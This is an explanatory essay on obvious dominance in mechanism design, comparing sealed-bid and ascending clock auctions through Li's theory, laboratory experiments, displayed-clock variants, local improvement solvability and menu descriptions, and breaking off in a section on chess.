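His bid determines whether he wins, but the price depends only on his rivals' bids. Bidding $11 instead of $10 matters only if the highest rival bid is between the two, and then he pays more than the object is worth to him. Bidding $9 matters only if the highest rival bid is between $9 and $10, and then he misses a bargain. Bidding $10 is therefore dominant.

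The table also describes the ascending clock auction if each row stands for the price at which the bidder plans to leave. The clock stops when only one bidder remains, so the winner pays the second-highest exit price. Li points out that Vickrey made his case for honest sealed bids by starting from the ascending auction, in which the right choice is easy to see, and then arguing that the sealed-bid auction is the same game.

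A clock auction allows more plans than the table lists, because bidders can usually see how many others remain. A bidder with two rivals could plan to leave as soon as one of them does, and no sealed bid can reproduce that plan. So the equivalence holds only for plans that consist of a single exit price.

This limit costs a bidder nothing if she has a private value, which means that she knows what the object is worth to her whatever anyone else thinks of it. If the object is worth something similar to everyone, as with the drilling rights to an oil field, another bidder's exit is a sign that it may be worth less than she thought. EconPort's *English Auction and Second-Price Sealed-Bid Auction*, part of an online handbook, notes that the equivalence then fails if there are more than two bidders. ("English auction" is another name for an ascending auction.)

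### The 1987 experiment

Levin, Kagel and Harstad (1987), in *Information Impact and Allocation Rules in Auctions with Affiliated Private Values*, provided early evidence that people bid better in clock auctions. Participants bid for a virtual prize whose cash value differed from bidder to bidder. Each knew her own value, and a high value for one bidder made high values for the others more likely. Prices in the clock auctions matched the theory after a short period of learning, while prices in the sealed-bid auctions stayed above the predicted level.

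Bidders in the sealed-bid auctions had plenty of chances to learn. According to EconPort, the experimenter wrote all the bids on a blackboard after each round, marked the highest and worked out the winner's profit. In the clock auctions, the price rose at fixed intervals, the experimenter announced how many bidders remained, and nobody who left could return.

Levin and colleagues attribute the gap to the different information bidders get in the two formats. In the sealed auction, bidding above one's value seems to raise the chance of winning at no cost, since the winner pays someone else's bid. Overbidding also often loses no money, because a bidder who bids $11 for a prize worth $10 still makes a profit whenever her highest rival bids less than $10. In the clock auction, she can see that the price has passed her value and that she would lose money if she won.

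The evidence was thin because the experiment had only two groups in each format. Participants who play thirty auctions together influence one another, so each group counts as a single observation. *Dominant Strategy Adoption and Bidders' Experience with Pricing Rules* (Harstad, 2001) had five groups in second-price auctions and three in clock auctions. Neither study was mainly about this comparison.

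Harstad also found that people who had already bid in an ascending auction made better sealed bids afterwards. Two further treatments suggested that part of the improvement came from thinking about prices one at a time, but most came from a crude awareness that overbidding loses money. Harstad thinks it is too optimistic to say that the clock teaches people to recognise the dominant strategy in the sealed-bid auction. A clock may make it easy to bid well in a particular auction without giving bidders an understanding they can use elsewhere.

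### The worst case against the best case

Li set out to define what the clock makes easier. The definition begins with the place where two plans part. An information set is an earliest point of departure for two plans if it meets three conditions:

1. The plans choose different actions there.
2. Play can reach it if the player follows one of the plans.
3. Play can reach it if the player follows the other.

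In the clock auction, the plans "leave at $9" and "leave at $10" first differ when the price is $9. They also call for different actions at $9.50, but that is not an earliest point of departure, because a player who leaves at $9 never reaches that price. In the sealed-bid auction, any two different bids first differ at the bidder's only information set.

Let S be the recommended plan, S′ any other plan, and t everything the player doesn't control, including other people's moves. Let u be the player's payoff.

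- S dominates S′ if u(S′, t) ≤ u(S, t) for every t.
- S obviously dominates S′ if, at every earliest point of departure, the largest possible u(S′, t) is no greater than the smallest possible u(S, t). Both the largest and the smallest are taken over every t that is consistent with play having reached that point.

Ordinary dominance compares two plans under the same circumstances, one column of the payoff table at a time. Obvious dominance requires the recommended plan to do at least as well in its worst case as the other plan does in its best case, even if those cases arise under different circumstances. A plan is obviously dominant if it obviously dominates every other plan.

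Bidding $10 in the sealed-bid auction fails this test. A bid of $11 might win at $8 and gain $2, while a bid of $10 might lose and gain nothing, so $10 does not obviously dominate $11. These two results come from different columns of the payoff table. A bidder who compares the bids one column at a time can see that $10 is never worse, but the definition describes a bidder who can't make that comparison.

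The clock solves the problem by removing columns from the payoff table. If it reaches $9 with rivals still in, the column for $8 is gone, because the auction would have ended at that price. Leaving yields 0 for certain. Staying, with a plan to leave at $10, yields either 0 or a profit. The worst result of staying equals the best result of leaving, so staying is obviously right. At $10, the column for $9.50 is also gone. Leaving yields 0, and staying until $11 yields either 0 or a loss, so leaving is obviously right. The same comparisons work at every other price.

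Staying at $9 is safe only if the bidder can count on himself to leave at $10. Obvious dominance assumes that he can, because it compares complete plans.

The result also depends on what happens when bidders leave at the same time, which *Generalizing Obvious Dominance with the Sure Thing Principle* (2022) calls a somewhat subtle issue in applying the idea to ascending auctions. Suppose the last two bidders both leave at $8 and a lottery gives one of them the object at that price. A bidder who values the object at $10 might then gain $2 by leaving, which is better than the worst result of staying, so staying is no longer obviously dominant. In Li's experiment, nobody wins if there is a tie. Li's later survey avoids ties by having the auctioneer ask the bidders one after another.

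This definition treats chance as another player. Ordinary dominance averages over random events instead, so, as Li notes, a bidder's equilibrium strategy becomes dominant if we replace all his rivals with computers that draw their bids at random in the way the rivals would have played in equilibrium. This is true even in an auction where finding that strategy takes calculus. The strategy doesn't become obviously dominant, because he might still do better with another bid and good luck.

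A mechanism is obviously strategy-proof (OSP) if every participant, whatever her preferences, has an obviously dominant strategy. Li shows that no group of participants in such a mechanism can deviate together in a way that makes all of them better off. If the first member to deviate ends up better off, then at the information set where she deviates, one possible result of deviating beats one possible result of the recommended plan, so the plan wasn't obviously dominant. A mechanism can be safe against such groups without being OSP. The sealed-bid second-price auction is an example, because only one bidder can win and the others end up with nothing.

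Li and Lo showed in 2023 that, among auctions in which a bidder with the highest value wins and only the winner pays, the obviously strategy-proof (OSP) ones are exactly the ascending auctions. Without those restrictions, OSP auctions belong to a larger family that Li calls personal-clock auctions.

### Mechanisms that look the same to a player

Li's Theorem 1 supports the claim that obvious dominance captures what a limited player can recognise. In each of two example mechanisms, player 1 chooses L or R and player 2 simultaneously chooses l or r. Player 1 prefers outcome A to B, B to C, and C to D.

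| | Mechanism 1, player 2 chooses l | Mechanism 1, player 2 chooses r | Mechanism 2, player 2 chooses l | Mechanism 2, player 2 chooses r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **L** | A | C | A | C |
| **R** | B | D | D | B |

L is dominant in mechanism 1, because A is better than B and C is better than D. It isn't dominant in mechanism 2, because if player 2 chooses r, L leads to C and R leads to B, which is better. But in both mechanisms, L can lead to A or C, and R can lead to B or D. A player who knows only which outcomes may follow each of her choices can't tell the two mechanisms apart.

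Li extends this to any game tree. A player's experience is the sequence of information sets at which she moved and the actions she took there. Two mechanisms are indistinguishable to her if we can match her information sets and actions in one with those in the other so that the same experiences are possible in both, and each experience can lead to the same outcomes in both. Li proves in Theorem 1 that a strategy is obviously dominant if and only if it is dominant in every mechanism she cannot distinguish from the real one.

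To a bidder, the second-price auction looks the same as the third-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the third-highest bid. In both, he submits a sealed bid and then either wins at a price no higher than that bid or gets nothing. But in the third-price auction, a bidder can gain by bidding more than the object is worth to him. If his value is $10 and his rivals bid $10.50 and $6, a bid of $10 loses, while a bid of $11 wins at $6 and gains $4. In a second-price auction, the $11 bid would win at $10.50 and lose 50 cents. Bidding one's true value is therefore not dominant in every auction that looks like the second-price auction, so it isn't obviously dominant in the second-price auction. Someone who overbids in the laboratory may be playing sensibly in an auction that he has slightly misunderstood.

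A clock bidder is safe from this kind of misunderstanding. In every mechanism he can't distinguish from the clock auction, leaving gives him nothing, and staying leads to a win at the price on the clock, a loss without payment, or another choice at a higher price. So whatever rule decides when he wins, he should stay while the price is below his value and leave once it is above.

To prove one direction of the theorem, Li takes a plan that isn't obviously dominant and builds a mechanism in which it fails. For example, a bidder who bids $10 in the new mechanism could lose, which is the worst result the real auction allows. If he bids $11, he wins at $8, which is one of the better results. He can't tell this mechanism from the real auction, and in it $10 is the wrong bid. For the other direction, suppose that a plan can do worse than another in some indistinguishable mechanism. Both results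 must also be possible in the real one, so the other plan's best case there beats the first plan's worst.

Models such as cognitive hierarchy and cursed equilibrium describe players who understand the rules but misjudge each other. In a strategy-proof mechanism, such players make no mistakes unless they choose at random, because their dominant strategy is best whatever the others do. These models therefore can't explain why people bid too much in sealed second-price auctions. Obvious dominance instead concerns people who misunderstand the rules themselves.

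### Promises that a bidder can check

Vickrey already worried about whether sealed bidders could trust the auctioneer. If a bidder with a value of $10 bids $10 and the next-highest bid is $6, he owes $6. But after opening the envelopes, a dishonest auctioneer can invent a bid of $9.99 and charge him that. The bidder can't detect the fraud, since he sees only his own bid and the price. If he expects it, he should bid less than $10. With a bid of $7, the auctioneer could invent a bid of $6.99, and the bidder would pay that and gain $3.01.

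In a clock auction, the same auctioneer could pretend that a rival is still bidding until the price reaches $9.50. The obviously dominant strategy of staying until $10 wouldn't protect the bidder from paying more than he should, but it would still be his best reply, because leaving sooner would give him nothing.

Theorem 2 generalises the example. Li imagines a planner who sends private messages to participants, one at a time, each with a list of acceptable replies, and who eventually announces an outcome. She can promise each participant only things whose breach he could detect, which Li calls bilateral commitments. She can't promise to approach people in a particular order, for instance, because each participant sees only his own messages. The planner can carry out a rule that assigns outcomes to combinations of preferences in this way, with every participant's strategy best whatever the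 others do and however she uses the freedom her promises leave her, if and only if some OSP mechanism implements the rule.

The two theorems are closely related. A planner who makes a bilateral commitment to a participant in effect promises to run one of the mechanisms that he can't tell apart. By Theorem 1, a strategy that is dominant in all of those mechanisms is obviously dominant.

Theorem 2 gives an auctioneer a reason to prefer the clock auction even if every bidder is skilled at strategy. Li's example is internet auctions run by central brokers, where bidders may be unable to verify that the other bidders exist. Li considers OSP too demanding when a trusted third party audits the auction and the bidders are experts.

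### Why the revelation principle fails

The revelation principle turns the clock auction into a second-price sealed-bid auction. The auctioneer asks each bidder once for her value, runs the clock in private, and withdraws each bidder when the price reaches the value she reported. The outcomes are the same and honest bidding is still a dominant strategy, but it is no longer obviously dominant.

Dominance carries over between the two auctions because it depends only on which combination of plans leads to which outcome, and that is the same in both. Obvious dominance also depends on what the bidder knows when she acts. In the clock auction, she makes a separate choice at each price, with fewer possibilities left each time, whereas in the sealed-bid auction she makes a single choice for every price while all the possibilities are still open.

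Designers who want obvious strategy-proofness (OSP) therefore can't restrict their search to direct mechanisms, but Li offers a weaker principle that narrows it. If you delete from an OSP mechanism every position that play never reaches when everyone follows the recommended strategies, the remaining mechanism is still OSP and implements the same rule. For example, if nobody's value can exceed $130, you can remove the last $20 from a clock that runs to $150. According to Li's survey, Andrew Mackenzie developed a revelation principle for OSP mechanisms in 2020.

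### The preferences of a bidder who cannot compare case by case

Another way to justify obvious dominance is to start from a theory of individual choice. In *Bounded Rationality and Robust Mechanism Design*, Zhang and Levin (2017) weaken the standard theory, in which a person assigns probabilities to the states of the world and picks the option with the highest expected value. The standard theory assumes monotonicity: if one option is at least as good as a second in every state, the person doesn't prefer the second. Zhang and Levin require this only when the first option's worst possible result is at least as good as the second's best.

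Their slides, *Partition Obvious Preference and Mechanisms Design* (2017), illustrate the difference with two problems:

| | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Problem 1, option A** | 20 | 8 |
| **Problem 1, option B** | 25 | 13 |
| **Problem 2, option A** | 13 | 8 |
| **Problem 2, option B** | 20 | 15 |

B is better in both states of both problems. In problem 2, a person can see this without looking at the states, because B yields at least 15 and A at most 13. In problem 1, A might yield 20 and B might yield 13, so a person who ignores the states may choose A.

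Such a person values an option f at

V(f) = α(f) × (best result of f) + (1 − α(f)) × (worst result of f),

where the weight α(f), between 0 and 1, can differ from option to option. In the extreme case, she judges one option by its best result and another by its worst, which is the comparison in Li's definition. Zhang and Levin prove that a strategy is obviously dominant if and only if everyone with preferences of this kind prefers it to any deviation, at every information set that play can reach.

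The slides also cover people who can distinguish some cases but not all. These people divide the states into groups, compare best and worst results within each group, and weigh the groups by their probabilities. Here is an example with four states in two groups:

| | Group 1: state 1 | Group 1: state 2 | Group 2: state 3 | Group 2: state 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **U** | 20 | 11 | 5 | 8 |
| **D** | 25 | 22 | 10 | 20 |

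Someone who can separate the two groups chooses D, because D yields at least 22 in group 1, where U yields at most 20, and at least 10 in group 2, where U yields at most 8. Across both groups together, D isn't obviously better, since it can yield as little as 10 and U as much as 20.

This gives a way to measure how much case-by-case thinking a sealed bid requires. A natural way to compare $10 with $11 is to group the cases by whether the highest rival bid is below $10, between $10 and $11, or above $11. These three groups are too broad for Zhang and Levin's bidder, because when the highest rival bid is somewhere below $10, a bid of $11 might gain almost $10 and a bid of $10 might gain only a few cents. To see that the two bids gain the same amount at each particular price, she has to treat every price as a separate case. The clock presents the prices one at a time, and the slides give this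 as a reason to use dynamic mechanisms for people who reason in broad groups.

The theory allows for overbidding but doesn't explain it. For a bidder with a value of $10, the best result of any serious bid is to win for almost nothing. The worst result is a payoff of zero for bids up to $10 and a loss for higher bids. If she gave the best result the same weight for every bid, she would never bid above $10. To overbid, she must give it more weight when she bids higher, perhaps because higher bids win more often. Obvious dominance is limited in the same way, since it identifies the auctions in which we should expect mistakes but not which mistakes people will make.

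### Li's auction experiment

Li tested the theory in August 2015 at Ohio State University with 144 students in 36 groups of four. Half the groups played ten sealed-bid second-price auctions and the other half played ten ascending clock auctions, so each format had 18 independent groups instead of two.

Each bidder's value for the prize was a common amount between $10 and $110, the same for the whole group, plus a private amount between $0 and $20. Bidders knew their total but not its parts. Even those with unusually high or low values had a reason to bid carefully, because their rivals were likely to have similar values. The instructions for the two formats were about equally long and easy to read, and gave no advice on how to bid. Sealed bidders had 90 seconds to choose and could revise their bids. Clock auctions lasted 113 seconds on average. After each auction, everyone saw the bids, their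 own profit and the winner's.

A clock auction doesn't show how high the winner would have gone, so Li compared the second-highest bid with the second-highest value. The gap between them is how far the actual price was from the price honest bidding would have produced. Clock auctions were 31 percentage points more likely than sealed-bid auctions to end within $2 of that price.

The same groups then played ten rounds of an unfamiliar variant in the same format. Li added it to test whether the clock's advantage came from the familiarity of ascending auctions. A random amount X, between $0 and $3, was added to the price, and bidders learned X only afterwards. In the sealed version, the highest bidder won only if his bid exceeded the second-highest bid plus X, and then he paid that sum. If he bid $10 and the next bid was $8, he won at $9.50 when X was $1.50 and got nothing when X was $2.50. In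 the clock version, the price rose by a further X after the second-last bidder had left, and the screen did not show whether one or two bidders remained. Honest bidding is dominant in both versions but obviously dominant only in the clock version. The clock auctions were 28 percentage points more likely than the sealed ones to end within $2 of the predicted price.

The average errors, ignoring their direction, were as follows:

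| | Sealed bids | Clock |
|---|---|---|
| **Standard auction, rounds 1–5** | $8.04 | $3.19 |
| **Standard auction, rounds 6–10** | $4.99 | $1.77 |
| **Auction with X, rounds 1–5** | $3.99 | $1.83 |
| **Auction with X, rounds 6–10** | $3.69 | $1.29 |

All four differences are statistically significant and large relative to the stakes, because a winner who bids honestly against honest rivals can expect a profit of only about $4. Sealed-bid errors were smaller in the variant than in the standard auction, but this doesn't mean that X made bidding easier, because the participants had already played ten auctions.

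In the standard auction, sealed bidders improved with practice, and their mistakes became more uniform. Prices averaged $1.59 below the prediction in the first five rounds, which is not a statistically significant difference, and $4.22 above it in the last five. The average absolute error in those last rounds was $4.99, so more than nine-tenths of the remaining error was overpricing. Five rounds of feedback had reduced the wild bids, but the overbidding that Levin and colleagues had found remained.

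Li also checked whether ordinary carelessness could produce these results. In quantal response equilibrium, players make mistakes but choose better options more often than worse ones, and they allow for each other's mistakes. In a clock auction with small steps, such players have many chances to leave by accident. A bidder who has a 98 percent chance of staying at each 25-cent step has less than an even chance of still being in after the price rises by $10. The model therefore predicts that clock prices will be far too low. In simulations with four bidders, it predicted larger errors in the clock auction than with sealed bids at every level of carelessness Li tried, but real bidders showed the opposite pattern. Their choices in the clock auction are evidently not independent from one step to the next.

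Spite is harder to rule out from the auctions alone. A bidder who expects to lose can bid above his value to make a rival pay more, and because the groups stayed together for ten rounds, he could also do it to retaliate. Li acknowledges that a repeated auction usually has no dominant strategy even when each round does, so the analysis has to assume that participants treated each round separately. Li later ran one-shot games with stakes twelve times as high, but these tested a procedure for choosing prizes in turn, not auctions. In those games, 40 percent of groups missed the predicted outcome in the strategy-proof version and 8 percent in the OSP version. This supports the theory in general and shows that its effect doesn't depend on repetition, but there is no matching test for the two auctions.

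Besides giving bidders a sequence of decisions, the clock showed them a rising price and the number of rivals still active. The price started at the highest multiple of $25 below the amount common to the group, which hinted at the others' values. None of these features should matter to a bidder with a dominant strategy, but any of them might help a confused one. In *Obviousness around the clock* (2022), Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch replicate Li's auctions and add three intermediate formats to test which of these features is responsible.

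## A clock shown after sealed bids: order of moves or presentation

The clock auction that Li tested combined a rising price, live decisions and a count of the remaining rivals. Only the live decisions make honest bidding obviously dominant, so some of the clock's advantage could have come from the other two features, which his theory treats as irrelevant.

For *Obviousness around the clock*, Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch ran five versions of the auction with 340 students in Berlin in late 2017. In two versions, bidders submitted sealed bids and then watched a price clock they could no longer influence. Someone who had bid €60 dropped out automatically when the rising price reached €60.

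| | How people bid | Do they watch a clock? | Do they see rivals leave? | Is honesty obviously dominant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Plain sealed bids** | One sealed bid | No | No | No |
| **Displayed clock, exits hidden** | One sealed bid | Yes, afterwards | No | No |
| **Displayed clock, exits shown** | One sealed bid | Yes, afterwards | Yes | No |
| **Live clock, exits hidden** | Stay or leave at each price | Yes | No | Yes |
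| **Live clock, exits shown** | Stay or leave at each price | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Participants bid in groups of four, with the same values as in Li's experiment. They played ten standard auctions and then ten with Li's random amount X. All the versions in the table have the same reduced normal form, except the live clock with exits shown.

### Splitting the clock's advantage

The plain sealed auction and the live clock with exits shown gave almost the same results as in Li's experiment. Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch measured how far losing bids were from the bidders' values, then divided the gap between these two versions into steps. After the first three rounds, the split was as follows:

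- Displaying a clock after the sealed bids closed about half of the gap.
- Letting people bid live, with exits still hidden, closed a further 12 percent, which is not statistically significant.
- Showing the exits during live bidding closed the remaining share, almost 40 percent.

If the clock helped only by making honest bidding obviously dominant, all of the gain should have come from live bidding. But showing a clock after sealed bids, which doesn't change the mechanism, had about four times the effect of live bidding.

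The shares depend on the order in which we add the features. Showing exits on the displayed clock closed another 25 percent of the gap, although this effect was not significant in a direct comparison. If we add the exits before live bidding, live bidding accounts for about a quarter of the gap, twice its share in the other order.

These figures also leave out the rounds in which live bidding helped most. In the first auction, the average error was €12 to €15 in the three versions with sealed bids and €6 to €10 in the two live ones. The errors were mostly bids far below people's values. This early advantage of live bidding matters for anyone who will take part in an auction only once, but it may have arisen because people were more familiar with live auctions. When the same participants moved on to the unfamiliar auctions with X, live bidding had no advantage even at the start, though by then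 everyone had played ten rounds.

Bidders who saw the clock only after bidding soon caught up with live bidders. Over the ten standard auctions, with exits hidden, their errors were on average €2.81 larger. If we compare each of their rounds with the live bidders' previous round, the difference shrinks to €0.71 and is no longer significant. The design creates a one-round delay, because these bidders place their first bid before seeing the clock run. With exits shown, the delay was about two rounds.

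The clock also changed the kind of mistake people made. In the plain sealed auction, bidders started too low and then learned to bid too high. Eventually about 40 percent of bids were more than €1 above the bidder's value. That share stayed below 20 percent in every other version. By the tenth auction, overbids outnumbered underbids three to one with plain sealed bids, while underbids outnumbered overbids about two to one with a displayed clock and hidden exits.

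The effect of seeing rivals leave is harder to explain, because a bidder who knows what the object is worth to her learns nothing useful from their exits. John Kagel and Levin had suspected such an effect in 2009, after testing a live clock with hidden exits on 13 people. In the Berlin data, bidders on a live clock with exits shown made errors about €1.55 smaller if, in the previous auction, a rival had left within €2 of their own value. No other version showed this pattern. Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch looked for it only after seeing the results, so it is a hypothesis for later experiments to test.

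They do regard the small effect of live bidding as good news for the strategy method, in which participants state their plans in advance. That conclusion may not extend to games where players, unlike bidders with private values, have to infer something from other people's moves. In Lin's dirty-faces game, people did much worse when they had to plan in advance and imagine what another player's silence would reveal.

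### How bidders seem to arrive at a bid

To explain why a clock that runs after the bids are in would affect bidding, Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch fitted two descriptions of a bidder's reasoning to the data. In the first, she compares all possible bids at once by their expected profit. In the second, she starts low and repeatedly considers whether to go one step higher. Both descriptions allow for errors and assume that costlier errors are rarer.

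From the fourth round on, the step-by-step description fitted best for every version with a clock, including those with sealed bids. The description in which people weigh all bids at once fitted best only for plain sealed bids. So people who had watched a clock seem to have imagined one when they chose their next sealed bid.

The estimates also suggest why bidders erred in different directions. In all versions, bidders responded about equally to the money at stake. They also avoided bids below their value more than the money alone would explain, but this was not true of bids above it. Near a bidder's value, bidding slightly too high costs about as much as bidding slightly too low. Someone who weighs all bids at once, and recognises only low bids as mistakes, therefore tends to bid too high. Someone who goes up in steps has many chances to stop early, so she tends to end slightly too low.

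One estimate fits poorly with the idea that a live clock makes people reason only about the cases that remain. In a small auction that Zhang uses as an example, a bidder values an object at $3.50, bids are whole dollars from $0 to $7, and nobody wins if there is a tie. Suppose her highest rival is equally likely to bid any of the eight amounts. Bidding $7 instead of $6 matters only if the highest rival bid is $6, in which case she wins the object at a loss of $2.50. Before the auction, the chance of this is one in eight, so the extra dollar costs her about 31 cents on average. If a live clock has reached $6 with a rival still in, the highest rival bid can only be $6 or $7, so staying in costs her $1.25 on average.

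Live bidders should therefore feel much stronger pressure to leave once the price is above their value. According to the estimates, they did not update the odds in this way. Those who stayed past their value acted as if the next step were still unlikely to win. Under obvious dominance, a bidder doesn't need to calculate odds and only has to notice that she can't profit from winning above her value. But the extra weight on avoiding high bids was about zero on the live clocks too, which suggests that most errors above value came from people who had not noticed this.

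Li acknowledges that people bid better when the presentation makes the link with an ascending auction salient, and he asks why it does.

### Comparing each bid with the next

Zhang's proposed answer is that bidders can use the order of bids, which obvious dominance ignores because it treats a player's plans as an unordered collection. Zhang's theory adds a neighbour relation to the usual description of a mechanism. This relation specifies which other plans count as neighbours of each plan. For bids, the natural neighbours are the next bid up and the next bid down.

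One plan improves on another if it is at least as good whatever the other players do and better in at least one case. Suppose a player starts with any plan, moves to a neighbouring plan that improves on it, and repeats this until no neighbour does. A mechanism is local improvement solvable if this search ends at a dominant strategy wherever it starts and whichever improvements the player picks.

The sealed-bid second-price auction passes this test. For the bidder who values the object at $3.50, each pair of neighbouring bids gives different results in only one case:

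| Lower and higher bid | The bids differ only if the highest rival bid is | Gain from the higher bid in that case |
|---|---|---|
| **$0 and $1** | $0 | $3.50 |
| **$1 and $2** | $1 | $2.50 |
| **$2 and $3** | $2 | $1.50 |
| **$3 and $4** | $3 | $0.50 |
| **$4 and $5** | $4 | −$0.50 |
| **$5 and $6** | $5 | −$1.50 |
| **$6 and $7** | $6 | −$2.50 |

If the highest rival bid is below both bids, the bidder wins at the same price with either. If it is above the lower bid, she wins nothing with either, since even a tie with the higher bid means no sale. If it equals the lower bid, the lower bid ties and wins nothing, while the higher bid wins and she pays the amount of the lower bid.

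In general, let v be the bidder's value, b the lower of two adjacent bids and p the highest rival bid. Raising her bid from b to b + 1 changes her payoff by v − b if p = b, and otherwise has no effect on it. The higher bid is therefore better when b is below v, and the lower bid is better when b is above v. With a value of $3.50, a bidder who starts at $1 moves to $2, $3 and then $4, and one who starts at $7 moves to $6, $5 and then $4. Both stop at $4, the first whole-dollar bid above $3.50. If her value were exactly $4, she would stop at $4 or $5, which would give her the same payoff in every case.

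This also proves that $4 is dominant, because every bid starts a chain that ends at $4, and each bid in the chain is at least as good as the one before it whatever the rivals bid. To compare $4 with $7 directly, the bidder would have to consider rival bids of $4, $5 and $6 separately. Each step of the chain involves only one case, and she needs to know only whether the price in that case is above or below her value.

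If every plan counts as a neighbour of every other, local improvement solvability is the same as having a dominant strategy. With fewer neighbours, the condition is harder to meet, because a player can get stuck at a plan that no small change improves, as in a Sudoku with two wrong digits.

### Why the clock might draw attention to the right comparison

Sealed bidders could follow the chain of comparisons, but being asked for a single number doesn't prompt them to. A live clock prompts a bidder to make each comparison in turn. When the price is $3, leaving now and staying until $4 lead to different results only if the last rival leaves at $3, so the bidder is in effect comparing bids of $3 and $4. A displayed clock requires no decisions from her, but it settles her sealed bid one price at a time. Zhang predicts that if two mechanisms produce the same outcomes and are local improvement solvable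 for the same reason, people will play better in the one that makes these comparisons more salient.

This prediction fits the large effect of the displayed clock, which obvious dominance doesn't predict. It doesn't cover the effect of seeing rivals leave, which Zhang attributes to learning from the environment.

The analyst has some discretion, because the theory doesn't say which plans people regard as neighbours. Even the live clock fails the test under another reasonable relation, in which two plans are neighbours if they differ only in the decision at one price. Suppose our bidder plans to leave at $2, but to stay until $6 if she is still in after that. If she changed only her decision at $2, she would stay until $6 and might win at $4 or $5 and lose money. Changing only a later decision would have no effect, because she would already have left. Neither change is an improvement, so she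 would be stuck with a plan to leave too early.

Zhang avoids this result by treating a plan on the clock as an exit price, with the next price up or down as its neighbours, because these are the plans the clock presents. This seems sensible for auctions. But the theory has no formal measure of what a presentation makes salient, so two researchers could make different predictions about less familiar mechanisms.

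### Comparison or feedback

The displayed clock could also help in a simpler way, by showing a bidder after each auction how her own bid succeeded or failed step by step. She may learn from this without comparing neighbouring bids. Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch lean towards this explanation, concluding in *Obviousness around the clock* that people don't look for dominance and have to discover it through feedback. Both explanations predict the one-round delay, so the experiment can't tell them apart, as Zhang acknowledges.

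First-round behaviour gives some support to the learning explanation. The instructions told participants that a clock would settle their bids, yet their first bids were no better than those in the plain sealed auction. But in the simplest game that Schotter and colleagues tested, showing people a tree before they chose simultaneously was enough to change their choices. Bidders may need to see a clock run before it helps them bid.

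Harstad's older experiments also tested a sealed auction in which bidders marked each price on an ordered list as acceptable or unacceptable, and their highest acceptable price became their bid. Bidders made much the same comparisons as they would with a clock, but their bids were often too low and varied widely. Experience with the list also improved later sealed bids less than experience with a live clock did. A series of yes-or-no questions is therefore not enough to reproduce the clock's benefit.

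Zhang interprets the carry-over from the clock to sealed bids as a sign that people learn a method of evaluating bids. But Harstad attributes most of it to people realizing that overbidding loses money, which they could learn from feedback alone. An experiment could better separate these explanations by leading bidders through comparisons of neighbouring bids before their first auction and giving them no results between rounds.

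People also make mistakes in this kind of task when they have no rivals. In the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure, a seller names the lowest price she would accept, and a random draw then sets an offer. She sells at the offered price if it is at least as high as hers. Naming her true value is dominant for the same reason as in a second-price auction. Timothy Cason and Charles Plott (2014) gave people a card they knew was worth $2, and five in six named a different price on their first decision. Zhang suggests giving people a list of prices and having them choose whether to sell at each one, but Harstad's results are a reason not to expect too much from lists.

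### Changing the cost of a mistake

Dominance doesn't depend on how much a bidder loses by following another plan, so someone who bids her value because she recognises that doing so is dominant should keep bidding it when those losses change. Sotiris Georganas, Levin and Peter McGee (2017) varied the losses from bidding above one's value in sealed second-price auctions, and bidding changed sharply. When McGee and Levin (2019) made similar changes in ascending clock auctions, bidding changed little.

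Zhang concludes that sealed bidders evaluate the payoffs directly, while clock bidders answer the question in front of them. The result also fits obvious dominance, because both theories predict that clock bidders will find the right plan without weighing the size of each possible loss. Repeating the experiment with a displayed clock would help distinguish the two explanations. If bidders who only watch a clock also ignored the changed losses, live decisions would not be necessary for bids to stay steady when losses change.

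### Changing only the description

A simpler option is to keep the sealed auction as it is and explain it better. The usual description is that the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. *Strategyproofness-Exposing Mechanism Descriptions* (Gonczarowski, Heffetz and Thomas, 2023) proposes a "menu description" instead. This first uses the other participants' choices to describe the results available to you, called your menu, and then explains that your own choice selects your favourite result from that menu.

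In a second-price auction, the other bids set a price, and your menu is to buy at that price or not buy. Your bid only determines which of the two you get. The argument for bidding honestly is therefore short. You can't influence the price, and if you bid your value, you buy exactly when the price is below it.

Gonczarowski and colleagues tested this wording in five-bidder auctions and found no difference in how often people bid their value. The same kind of description did increase straightforward choices in a voting procedure that selects the median vote. In matching, where applicants rank the places they want, Gonczarowski, Heffetz and colleagues (2024) found that a menu description improved understanding of strategy-proofness but had small average effects on behaviour.

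In Zhang's view, we should expect the auction result if comparing neighbouring bids is what helps. With the menu description, the bidder has to imagine buying at a price she doesn't know and compare two outcomes instead of two bids, so someone thinking of bidding $6 isn't prompted to consider $5. But the result fits the learning explanation just as well, because new wording doesn't change what bidders see after each round. People may also have skimmed the text or not connected it with the number they had to enter.

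### Using a displayed clock

A displayed clock is attractive to an organiser who can't gather bidders at one time, because it leaves the incentives of the sealed auction unchanged. EBay's proxy bidding, in which a bidder enters a limit and the site bids on her behalf, works similarly. Zhang recommends such displays for online auctions, and for procurement auctions with a falling price. The benefit appears only after bidders have watched a clock, so someone who bids once would need a practice round first. Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch suggest in *Obviousness around the clock* that people could practise against computer bidders.

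A clock shown after sealed bids doesn't offer the protection against dishonest auctioneers that Li identified in live clock auctions, because the auctioneer already has every bid when the clock starts.

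## Chess, Sudoku and a number-picking game: tests of the formal measures

In the Berlin auctions, live bidding helped less than obvious dominance would suggest, and a display that left the rules unchanged helped more. But a clock changes several things at once, so it is hard to judge a measure of simplicity from auctions. We can also apply the measures to games whose difficulty we already roughly know. Chess and Sudoku are hard, while a number-picking game that Zhang proposes takes one line of arithmetic.

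### Chess and the player's own future

If White can force a win in chess, White has a strategy that specifies a move for every position White might face and wins whatever Black does. With a win counted as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0, the strategy's worst result from every position it reaches is 1, and no other move can lead to more than 1. The strategy is therefore obviously dominant, as is staying in a clock auction until the price reaches one's value, but nobody finds the winning chess strategy obvious.

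Obvious dominance does not require a player to think case by case about her opponent's moves, but it assumes that she can plan all of her own. A winning move guarantees White a win only if White also finds every later winning move. Li lists planning one's own moves as a separate difficulty from thinking about hidden moves and reasoning about other people's beliefs, and adds that there are others.

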